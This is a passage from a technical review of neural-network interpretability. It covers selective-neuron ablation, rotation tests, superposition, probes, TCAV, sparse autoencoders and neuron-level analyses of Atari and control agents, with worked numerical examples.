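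The two of them later joined a study that explains more of the disagreement, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023). It followed ResNet-50 networks as they learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start lowered the final accuracy, but starting the penalty after one pass did little harm. So selective units do seem to be needed, but only for a short time at the start of training.

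Ranadive and colleagues removed units from the fully trained networks, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers this did less damage than removing units in random order, but in the last group of layers it did more. They think the selective units in the earlier layers are left over from a stage when the network relied on crude shortcuts. The difference between layers fits the negative correlation on CIFAR-10, which came mainly from early layers, and the importance of bed and snow units in the last convolutional layers of scene classifiers.

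The findings about late layers still conflict. Morcos and colleagues saw no relationship between selectivity and importance in those layers, and *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) found that removing selective units near the output improved classification. Redundancy may explain part of the conflict, since Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time and Ranadive and colleagues removed many. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that did both. Selectivity looked unimportant when they removed single units and mildly beneficial when they removed several.

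### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

In a second paper from 2020, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that vague claims have prolonged such disputes. No experiment could refute the statement that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network. The claim that a network contains selective neurons can be tested, but finding some would not show that they do anything. Their example of a strong claim is that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that ablating more selective neurons will lower it further. They also offer a rival prediction that, if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction spread over several neurons should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons. They cite the image-generator experiments as a good example of testing a causal claim.

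Several recent experiments come closer to this standard by choosing neurons based on what the neurons respond to, predicting what will fail, and including a comparison. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku and has neurons for cells where only one digit is possible. On boards with two such cells, replacing the activation of one cell's neuron with its mean lowered the probability of the correct digit in that cell by 0.59 and barely affected the other cell.

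In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) suppressed the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the vision part of a model that handles images, sound and text. The model could then identify almost no faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing units for those other categories left face identification almost intact. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues had fine-tuned the model so that units with similar responses lie close together, which may have made its units' roles easier to separate than in an ordinary network.

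In language models, the effect seems to shrink with model size. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word such as "match". Ablating these neurons changed the output three to five times as much as ablating comparable groups in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion.

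Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, found neurons with a clear meaning that did not help repair a model's output. The model fills in hidden parts of radar images and works less well when the images contain speckle, a grainy kind of noise. Thirty-six of its neurons respond selectively to speckle. For each scene, Singh and Krishna ran a clean and a speckled version through the model, then copied these neurons' activations from the clean run into the speckled one. This made the output slightly worse, recovering −2.5 per cent of the lost quality. Doing the same with 64 other neurons recovered 44.1 per cent.

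It is unsurprising that the 64 neurons did better, because Singh and Krishna had picked them for their estimated effect on the output, although the test used new scenes. More importantly, 96.5 per cent of the improvement remained when Singh and Krishna held the 36 speckle neurons at their noisy values. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require any change in the neurons that most obviously responded to the problem.

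A neuron's effect on the output depends on its outgoing connections as well as on what activates it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore measure each neuron's contribution to an output. A simple version of this measure multiplies the neuron's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. If the activation is 5 and the derivative is −0.2, the contribution is −1, so a very active neuron can lower the score. They applied a more stable version to a ResNet-50 and grouped channels that tend to contribute together. When they used these groups to choose about 2 per cent of the channels for "black widow" and removed them, accuracy on that spider fell greatly and other classes were largely unaffected. Across ImageNet's classes, they could eliminate a class by removing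 fewer channels if they chose them by contribution rather than by activation.

Even if overwriting a set of neurons changes a model's output, they may not be the only neurons that matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of 12 neurons in language models where overwriting the group's activations changed the model's answer. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Overwriting a few of the neurons was usually enough to change the answer, and in many cases subsets with no neurons in common could each do so.

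A readable neuron can also seem irrelevant because others carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an example from a small language model built to have readable units. Ablating a unit that separates grammatical words such as "the" from content words had almost no effect on the model's predictions. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", and recommends removing the feature's direction from all the units that carry it.

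## Is the single neuron the right unit of explanation?

Researchers mostly visualise, label and ablate one neuron at a time. But a layer's neurons are only one set of axes for describing its activations. In a layer with 256 channels, the activations at one position of an image are 256 numbers, which define a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each channel is an axis of that space. A weighted mixture of channels is a direction in it, and a feature could in principle lie along any direction.

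### The rotation test

In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that random mixtures of high-level neurons seemed as meaningful as individual neurons. If that were generally true, there would be no reason to study single neurons. Zhou and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes.

Suppose a layer has two units, one for snow and one for trees, so that snow produces the activations (1, 0) and a tree produces (0, 1). Rotating these points by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second number is now the same for both, so the second unit no longer has a simple label. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it.

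Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer's activations in 256 dimensions, then repeated the *Network Dissection* labelling. The number of different concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations, they also retrained the layers above. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. The readable units are therefore a result of how training arranges the layer, and an almost equally accurate network could lack most of them.

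Some rotated units looked like better detectors in their top-activating patches than they were. One seemed to detect heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

The test compares neurons with random directions, which are a weak baseline because each one mixes all 256 units. It shows that neurons are much more readable than a typical direction, but a search could still find a direction that is more readable than any neuron.

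### Why the ReLU favours the neuron axes

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer an explanation for the result. The ReLU acts on each neuron's sum separately. They ask which linear changes to a layer's sums before the ReLU can be matched by a linear change after it.

Swapping two neurons passes this test because the result is the same whether the swap comes before or after the ReLU. Multiplying a neuron's sum by a positive number also passes, but rotation fails. If the sums are (1, −1), the ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. For almost every rotation, no linear map applied after the ReLU can correct the difference for all inputs.

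Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only invertible linear changes a ReLU layer allows are reordering its neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. They also prove that the neuron axes are the only finite set of directions, apart from their negatives, that every such change maps onto itself. Other common element-wise functions single out the axes in much the same way, while a layer with no such function allows any invertible linear change. If a feature has a neuron to itself, a ReLU can cut it off at zero without disturbing the other features.

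The proof is about the ReLU, not concepts, so Godfrey and colleagues also ran the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation reduced the number of readable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It did not change the number in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU that normally follows each block of layers. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks this ReLU, rotation increased the number. Before rotation, both networks without this ReLU had far fewer readable units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

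This is good evidence that the ReLU helps align features with neurons, but the alignment is incomplete. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small network to the later layers of another, trained from different random weights. If the two had learned the same neurons in a different order, reordering and rescaling the channels at the join would have preserved accuracy. Instead, it lowered accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers, whereas an unrestricted linear map barely lowered it. Much of what the networks shared seems to have been spread across combinations of neurons.

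### When one neuron carries several features

The main argument against explaining networks by single neurons is that many neurons are polysemantic. By the strict definition of Barez and colleagues, a polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour on both. Any single label for such a neuron is wrong part of the time, and ablating the neuron damages two abilities at once.

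One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. For example, two ReLU neurons can store three features if wheels activate only the first neuron, fur activates only the second, and letters activate both. Three neurons in the next layer can then recover the features from these two activations.

| Image contains | n₁ | n₂ | Wheels: ReLU(n₁ − n₂) | Fur: ReLU(n₂ − n₁) | Letters: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
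|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Letters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheels and fur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top-activating examples for neuron 1 would be a mixture of wheels and letters, so the neuron would seem to have no single meaning. The next layer can still identify each feature correctly when only one is present. When wheels and fur appear together, their activations add up to (1, 1), and the next layer responds as if it had received letters. If that happens in one image out of a thousand, the error may be acceptable in exchange for representing a third feature. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles, so features interfere less.

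Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but their presence does not prove that it is occurring. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

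### Probes and concept vectors

If a feature lies along a direction, the simplest way to find it is to supply examples. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network itself stays fixed. It usually takes the form

p(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights define a direction. In the example above, w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5 give a positive sum for wheels and a negative one for fur or letters. The probe can therefore pick out wheels, although neither neuron can do so alone.

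Probes take little compute, and researchers have used them to look for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban and for strategic concepts in chess programs. Probes need testing on new examples, because a linear probe on 512 neurons can fit almost any labelling of up to 513 images, including a random one. A probe's success also shows only that the information is present. Amnesic probing tests whether the network uses the information by removing it from the activations and measuring whether the network's behaviour changes.

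Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, connects such a direction to the output. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept vector v points from the random side of the boundary to the striped side, at right angles to it. For each zebra photograph x, the program computes

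S(x) = ∇y(h)·v,

where y(h) is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations and ∇y(h) is its gradient. S(x) measures how fast the score would rise if the activations moved a little towards "striped". If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If 80 out of 100 are positive, the score is 0.8. Researchers repeat the process with different random pictures to check that the score is not a product of chance.

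The score counts signs and ignores sizes, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1. If most of the striped example pictures show animals on grassland, the vector may point partly towards grassland. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) point out in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* that TCAV is better suited to testing concepts than to discovering them, because someone has to think of the concept and gather data for it.

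### Finding structure without labels

Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for groups of channels that are active together. It starts from a matrix A with one row per image position and one column per channel. A thousand images from a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels give 196,000 rows and 512 columns. The program then looks for two smaller matrices that minimise

‖A − WH‖², with every entry of W and H at least zero.

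Each row of H is a factor, which describes a group of channels by listing how much each channel belongs to it. Each row of W lists how strongly each factor is present at one position. Suppose three positions have the activations (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 3). Two factors, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), explain them exactly. The first position is 2 times factor 1, the second is 3 times factor 2, and the third is factor 1 plus 3 times factor 2. Arranging a column of W back into the shape of the image gives a map of where one factor occurs, which people can inspect like an ordinary activation map.

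The method suits layers that follow a ReLU because their activations are never negative. Factors can only add to one another, not cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Researchers have used the method on an agent trained on the game CoinRun.

Researchers usually choose far fewer factors than the layer has channels, so the method summarises the layer and does not separate features in superposition. In the example of wheels, fur and letters, two factors can reproduce the activations perfectly by copying the two neurons, and letters then appear as a mixture of wheels and fur. Different starting values can also lead to different factors.

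Bäuerle and colleagues group images instead of channels. They record how every channel in a layer responds to an image, and average each channel over its positions so that an animal at the top of a picture counts the same as one at the bottom. They divide each channel's average by its largest absolute value across the dataset, so that a channel that ranges up to 10 doesn't outweigh one that ranges up to 1. They then use the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to find dense groups of images whose scaled averages are similar. HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, and it can leave out images that fit no group. Each group is called a Neural Activation Pattern, or NAP.

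In a late layer of one version of ResNet-50, they found a group of pictures of people holding fish. At the output, some of the groups for fish classes also contained only fish held by people. They checked the training images for one of these classes, tench, and nearly all showed someone holding the fish. The network may therefore have learned the person as well as the fish. A search through one channel's top images could miss this, because the pattern may consist of moderate activations in many channels.

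The method has its own limitations. HDBSCAN puts each image in at most one group, so a picture with both wheels and fur cannot belong to both a wheel group and a fur group. Early layers gave fewer groups, and they were harder to interpret, probably because these layers respond to colours and edges, and two photographs of dogs can differ in most of these. The groups also depend on which images are chosen. Bäuerle and colleagues checked their interpretations only in an informal study with eight machine-learning practitioners, and they describe the method as an addition to other tools.

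### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Here h is the list of activations, z the list of features and ĥ the reconstruction. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

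loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activations. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number does not change when an activation changes slightly, so it would provide no gradient for training.

The penalty separates the three features in the earlier example. Suppose the autoencoder has three feature directions of length 1, namely (1, 0) for wheels, (0, 1) for fur and (0.71, 0.71) for letters. It can reconstruct the activations (1, 1) by setting wheels and fur to 1 each, at a penalty of 2λ, or by setting letters alone to 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favours the second. If the image contained wheels and fur, the autoencoder would still represent it as letters, because both cases produce the same activations in this layer.

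The directions must have a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty simply by making the features smaller and the directions longer. Even with fixed lengths, the penalty tends to make the feature values too small. Many newer versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest features and sets the others to zero.

### Do the new features beat the neurons?

The best-known test on images is by Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They trained autoencoders on several layers of a CLIP vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs, and scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are. Their monosemanticity score is in effect

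MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ,

summed over all pairs of different images. Here aₙ is the feature's activation for image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to another network, DINOv2. (The formula they print divides by the number of pairs, but their scores of up to 1 make sense only with division by the total weight.) A feature that is active only on koalas scores high, and one that is active on phones and rulers scores low.

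They checked the score against people's judgements. Seventy-one participants compared 1,000 pairs of image sets and said which set in each pair looked more focused on one thing. Each set showed the 16 images that most activated one neuron or feature. The majority answer agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose above 90 per cent for the largest differences.

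The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer. With an autoencoder that had as many features as the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. With 64 times as many features, the best reached 1.00. The average improvement was much smaller. Original neurons averaged about 0.01, and features from autoencoders of the same width averaged 0.03 to 0.17. When similarity was measured with a version of CLIP, the averages were 0.48 for neurons and 0.52 to 0.61 for features.

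Part of the gap probably comes from how the score weights images for neurons that are never off. The original activations can be positive or negative, so rescaling puts a typical image at about 0.5. A pair of such images gets a weight of 0.25, compared with 1 for the strongest pair. A set of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs, only 120 of which come from the top 16 images, so the ordinary pairs determine the score. This would explain why the best and worst original neurons had the same score to two decimal places. An autoencoder feature is zero for most images, so those images get no weight.

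The choice of layer also favoured the autoencoders. Pach and colleagues took most of the activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its output. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream acts on its axes one by one, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with them. Neurons in this kind of layer should therefore be hard to read, according to the ReLU argument. The study is good evidence for looking beyond the axes of the residual stream, but weaker evidence for giving up on the channels of a convolutional network. Barez and colleagues also cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found more readable representations in the wide hidden layers of language models, where an element-wise function does act on each neuron.

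Pach and colleagues also showed that their features can change a model's output. They attached the autoencoder to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, then showed LLaVA a blank white picture and asked it to say in one word what the picture showed. They set one feature at a time to a high value. The average similarity between LLaVA's answer and the images that most activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. The similarity between an image and a random class name is 0.185, and between an image and its correct class name it is 0.283. They did not compare this effect with that of changing single neurons.

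The more readable features reconstructed the network's activations less accurately. When Pach and colleagues allowed only one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the reconstruction captured 31 per cent of the variation in the activations. With 50 active features it captured 75 per cent, and the average score fell to 0.07. The part that the reconstruction misses may matter to the network, and it will not appear in a list of features. Neurons do not have this problem, because they are the values the network computes with.

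According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features, though broader groups of features are more stable. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of features may almost never activate. A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that fit its label. In one language model, a feature for words starting with S did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word included part of the S feature's direction. Someone who trusted the S feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

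For a concept that people can already name, a probe may work better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests to a language model more reliably than probes built on autoencoder features, especially when the requests differed from the training examples. This suggests that rewriting activations as sparse features can discard useful information. It doesn't settle how those features compare with individual neurons, because a linear probe can use all the neurons at once. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work on specific safety problems.

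Anthropic's interpretability team, which had helped to popularise sparse autoencoders, announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives priority to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still inspects models' internal activations to investigate and monitor their behaviour.

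## What do neurons in Atari-playing agents detect, and how many are used?

Researchers began looking inside game-playing agents soon after DQN appeared. Atari games were a convenient place to start because the screens are simple and most agents use the same small network, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in their 2015 DQN paper.

### The standard network

An Atari frame is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. A program converts it to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three frames before it. The stack passes through three convolutional layers and then a dense layer, in which every neuron receives all the values from the previous layer. In a DQN agent, the output layer has one neuron for each action.

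| Layer | Channels or neurons | Filter and stride | Size of each map | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 32 | 8 by 8, stride 4 | 20 by 20 | 8 by 8 |
| Convolutional 2 | 64 | 4 by 4, stride 2 | 9 by 9 | 20 by 20 |
| Convolutional 3 | 64 | 3 by 3, stride 1 | 7 by 7 | 36 by 36 |
| Dense | 512 | none | none | whole screen |

The network has 160 channels, few enough for a person to watch all their activation maps at once. An activation in the third layer can depend on nearly a fifth of the screen in each of the four frames.

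### Maps of the last hidden layer

The earliest studies looked at the dense layer as a whole. Mnih and colleagues (2015) published a map of its activations. In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor turned such maps into a method for explaining an agent's behaviour. They trained DQN agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded the layer's 512 activations in 120,000 game states. They compressed each state's activations to 50 numbers, then used the t-SNE algorithm to place every state as a point on a map.

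t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that two points are neighbours. It then arranges the points so that the probabilities on the map match the original ones as closely as possible. States that produce similar activations usually end up close together, but the distance between two separate clusters means little. Zahavy and colleagues coloured the points by the agent's value estimate and by features they had programmed for each game, such as the position of the ball. They then looked at the frames in each cluster and described it by hand.

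In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so the ball gets above the wall and keeps hitting bricks from there. The agent had learned this strategy, and the map separated its stages. Three clusters covered the digging, and they differed in whether the ball was heading for the tunnel, on the right, or bouncing back. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was complete, then moved to others that differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks.

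One cluster came from a bug in the game emulator that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent's value estimate for these states was as high as for other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues take this as evidence that the layer reflects how the game works, not just how the screen looks. But these frames probably also look unusual, since the ball is above a wall with no complete gap.

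The Seaquest map helped explain why the agent played badly. The player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The clusters separated high from low oxygen, and states with a diver on board from states without one. The agent used this information when surfacing, and had learned not to surface completely without a diver. But its value estimate did not rise when a diver was available to collect, and it sometimes shot at divers. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, whereas divers bring a large bonus only when six are on board. DQN's training also clips every reward to between −1 and 1.

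The clusters in these maps may group game states by appearance rather than meaning. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) points out that Atari scenes are largely fixed, so states with the same meaning usually also look alike. One could check this by making the same map from an untrained network, or from the pixels alone.

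The maps can also be unstable. Zhang and colleagues collected nearly 25,000 states from an agent trained on CoinRun, a game that generates new levels. Halving the number of states drastically changed the t-SNE map, as did changing the random seed. They proposed training a small extra network alongside the agent to place states on a map and group them. This map stayed the same in both tests, and most ratings by 15 people indicated that its groups were meaningful. However, training the extra network also made the agent's own clusters denser, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary agent.

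Even a stable map with good clusters describes the layer as a whole rather than its individual neurons, because the cluster for "diver on board" could come from one neuron that responds to divers or from small changes in all 512 neurons.

### The Atari Zoo

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) made it possible to study single neurons across many agents by releasing agents for 55 games, trained with seven algorithms. Three of the algorithms are value-based (DQN and two successors, Rainbow and Ape-X), two are policy-gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA), and two are evolutionary (ES and Deep GA). The evolutionary algorithms make random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the score, without computing gradients. All seven use the same convolutional layers, so differences between the agents should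 come from training.

Such and colleagues' software can make videos that show the game next to the activations of every neuron. In a video of an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest, the brightest spot in the third convolutional layer followed the player's submarine. To check this, they searched frames from the agent's own play for the patches that most activated that spot's channel, and found that these patches contained the submarine.

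The two checks support each other. The patches show what the channel responds to most strongly, and in the film its peak follows the submarine even when the activation is not at its highest. But Seaquest also has enemy submarines, and Such and colleagues did not measure how the channel responds to them. They also did not ablate the channel, so their work does not show whether the agent used it to steer.

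The same search found two interpretable channels in the first layer of a Rainbow agent. One always peaked at the same place on the screen, so later layers may use it as a fixed point for locating other things. The other responded to blinking objects. In Seaquest, the submarine can blink before it runs out of oxygen, and the oxygen meter blinks when it is low. Blinking only shows across frames, so this channel must compare the frames in the stack.

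In image classifiers, the first layer nearly always contains clear edge detectors. Such and colleagues saw filters resembling edge detectors in many of the agents trained with gradients, but the edges were never as crisp as those in image classifiers. They suggest this is because Atari screens are less visually complex than photographs. In games where an agent failed to learn, its filters looked more like random noise.

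These agents also gave more weight to the newest frame than to the three older ones. The balance varied between games and roughly indicates how much an agent relies on the past. Such and colleagues ranked games by how much weight DQN's filters gave the older frames. Three of the top four were among the eight games in which a 2016 study, using a more rigorous method, had found that DQN uses its memory.

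The evolved agents' filters were less regular and showed no preference for the newest frame, and Such and colleagues found no submarine neuron in these agents. Their activations seemed more spread out. This could mean that gradient training favours specialised neurons, but the agents also played differently. In Seaquest, every ES and Deep GA agent dived to the bottom and shot fish until its oxygen ran out, whereas the value-based agents surfaced for air. An agent that never surfaces may have less need to track its height. A fair test would compare agents that play equally well.

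Such and colleagues also compared agents by the game states they visited. Activations from different agents cannot be placed on the same t-SNE map, because each agent's hidden layer has its own set of features. They instead mapped the game's memory, a list of 1,024 bits that describes the state of the game in the same way for every agent. On this map, the A2C and ES agents visited similar states in Seaquest, and Ape-X visited different ones.

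Activation maximisation, applied to stacks of four frames, gave mixed results. The image for one output neuron of a Rainbow agent seemed to show the submarine's position and the seabed. Images for DQN's output neurons showed nothing recognisable. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses lanes of traffic, the image for one of three neurons in Rainbow's dense layer showed what looked like lanes.

The synthetic images were most useful alongside real frames. For one third-layer channel in Rainbow, the synthetic image contained objects that blinked from frame to frame. The real patches that activated the channel most showed the submarine blinking and about to explode. The synthetic image for another channel was hard to interpret, but its top patches showed the submarine close to the surface. Such and colleagues tuned some of the settings by hand to get clearer images, so some of the failures may be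 due to the method rather than the neurons.

### Removing neurons from an agent

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, tested whether agents depend on their neurons. They knew of no earlier work that had used ablation to interpret a reinforcement-learning agent. Their agents controlled a pole or pendulum rather than playing Atari games, using a small network with two dense hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons.

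The agent's three tasks were to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and then balance it, to swing up a pendulum with no cart, and to balance a pole on a cart without swinging it up first. Meyes and colleagues set blocks of neighbouring neurons to zero for a whole episode, covering 5 to 90 per cent of a layer. The table gives the results for 30 per cent.

| Task | Block removed from first layer | Block removed from second layer |
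|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | Usually worse | Much worse |
| Swing up a pendulum | Usually worse | Usually little effect |
| Balance a pole on a cart | No effect | Much worse, with few exceptions |

In both swing-up tasks, removing some first-layer blocks did not lower the score, and removing others raised it. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first group was redundant or unused, and that some neurons may have been working against each other.

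They also propose that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. This fits the table, since damage to the first layer mattered only when the agent had to swing something up, and damage to the second layer mattered most when there was a cart. But they trained a separate agent for each task, so the three networks may differ in other ways. Training one agent on all three tasks would be a better test.

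In the first task, few neurons had activations that correlated strongly with the agent's actions, so single neurons explained little of its behaviour. But when Meyes and colleagues mapped the activations of the whole first layer over time, they found two distinct patterns during balancing. The layer switched between them as the agent moved the cart one way and then the other. The layer as a whole therefore carried clear information about direction, even though most of its neurons carried little individually.

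The relationship between these correlations and performance differed between tasks. In the two cart tasks, the agents scored best when the correlations varied little from neuron to neuron. In the pendulum task, stronger and more varied correlations went with higher scores. One training method and three tasks don't provide enough evidence to explain the difference.

### Neurons that stop responding

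If an agent can lose almost a third of a layer without harm, some of its neurons may not be doing anything. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many neurons fall silent during training. They gave each neuron a score:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|].

Here hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i in state x, E is the average over a sample of states, and H is the number of neurons in the layer. The score is a neuron's mean absolute activation divided by the average for its layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold.

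Suppose a layer has four neurons with mean absolute activations of 4, 2, 0.02 and 1.98. The layer's average is 8/4 = 2.

| Neuron | Mean absolute activation | Score | Dormant at a threshold of 0.025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | No |
| B | 2 | 1 | No |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes |
| D | 1.98 | 0.99 | No |

Dividing by the average allows comparison between layers whose activations differ in size. If every activation in the layer were a thousand times smaller, the scores would stay the same. But the mean doesn't show how a neuron's activation varies across states. Neuron C might have an activation of 0.02 in every state, or 20 in one state out of a thousand and zero in the rest. In the second case, it could be detecting something rare and important.

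For their main analysis, Sokar and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by setting the threshold to zero, so they counted only neurons that were silent in every sampled state. The share of such neurons in DQN agents rose steadily during training. It also rose in a newer value-based agent and in agents that controlled simulated bodies.

They traced dormant neurons mainly to DQN's training targets, which keep changing because they include the network's own estimates. To imitate this, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data. The number of dormant neurons jumped at each shuffle, but fell when the labels stayed fixed throughout training. To remove the effect of changing inputs, they also trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games. The number of dormant neurons still increased unless the targets were fixed too.

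Neurons that became dormant usually remained so. Removing them during training did not lower the agents' scores, which suggests that most did not detect rare events. Having many dormant neurons did seem to impair later learning. When Sokar and colleagues trained such a network to copy a well-performing agent, its performance got worse as training continued, whereas a network with new random weights kept improving.

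ReDo, a remedy for dormant neurons, periodically gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the change hardly affects the output at first. On 17 Atari games, ReDo kept DQN's performance from collapsing when the agent made more weight updates per step of play. Resetting random neurons, or the most active ones, made agents perform much worse.

A neuron that never activates needs no label when explaining an agent, but it is less clear whether neurons with low but non-zero scores need one. ReDo worked best with a threshold of 0.1, so agents could evidently do without many weakly active neurons, though some of these may have been useful.

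Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that activations are a poor guide to whether a neuron can still learn. They use the same formula but replace the neuron's activation with the size of the gradient that reaches it. In a plain ReLU network, the two measures agree about neurons that always output zero, because a ReLU passes back no gradient when its output is zero.

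In newer networks, measures based on activations and gradients can disagree. With some activation functions, an output near zero does not mean that a neuron is off. Some networks add the outputs of several branches, and the sum does not show what each neuron contributed. Others rescale the activations within a layer, which can hide differences between neurons. In a network with branches and rescaling that controlled a simulated dog, ReDo reset many neurons that still received large gradients and missed others that received almost none. Resetting neurons with small gradients instead gave higher scores, and removing them did less damage than removing neurons with small activations.

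This is a good argument for using gradients to decide which neurons to reset, but a weaker one for using them to decide which neurons need explaining, because a neuron that already works well may receive little gradient. The main experiments also used simulated bodies, not Atari games. The standard Atari network has ReLUs, no branches and no rescaling, so the activation score should work better there.

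### How few neurons can play Pong?

Norton (July 2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many neurons an agent uses when it cannot change what its convolutional layers detect. The three convolutional layers keep their random starting weights, and PPO trains only the layers after them. The first trained layer has 64 neurons. Norton counts a neuron as active if its mean activation is above 0.01.

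| Game | Active neurons with frozen random layers | Active neurons with trained layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1 to 11 | 58 to 64 |
| Breakout | 17 to 26 | 52 to 59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |

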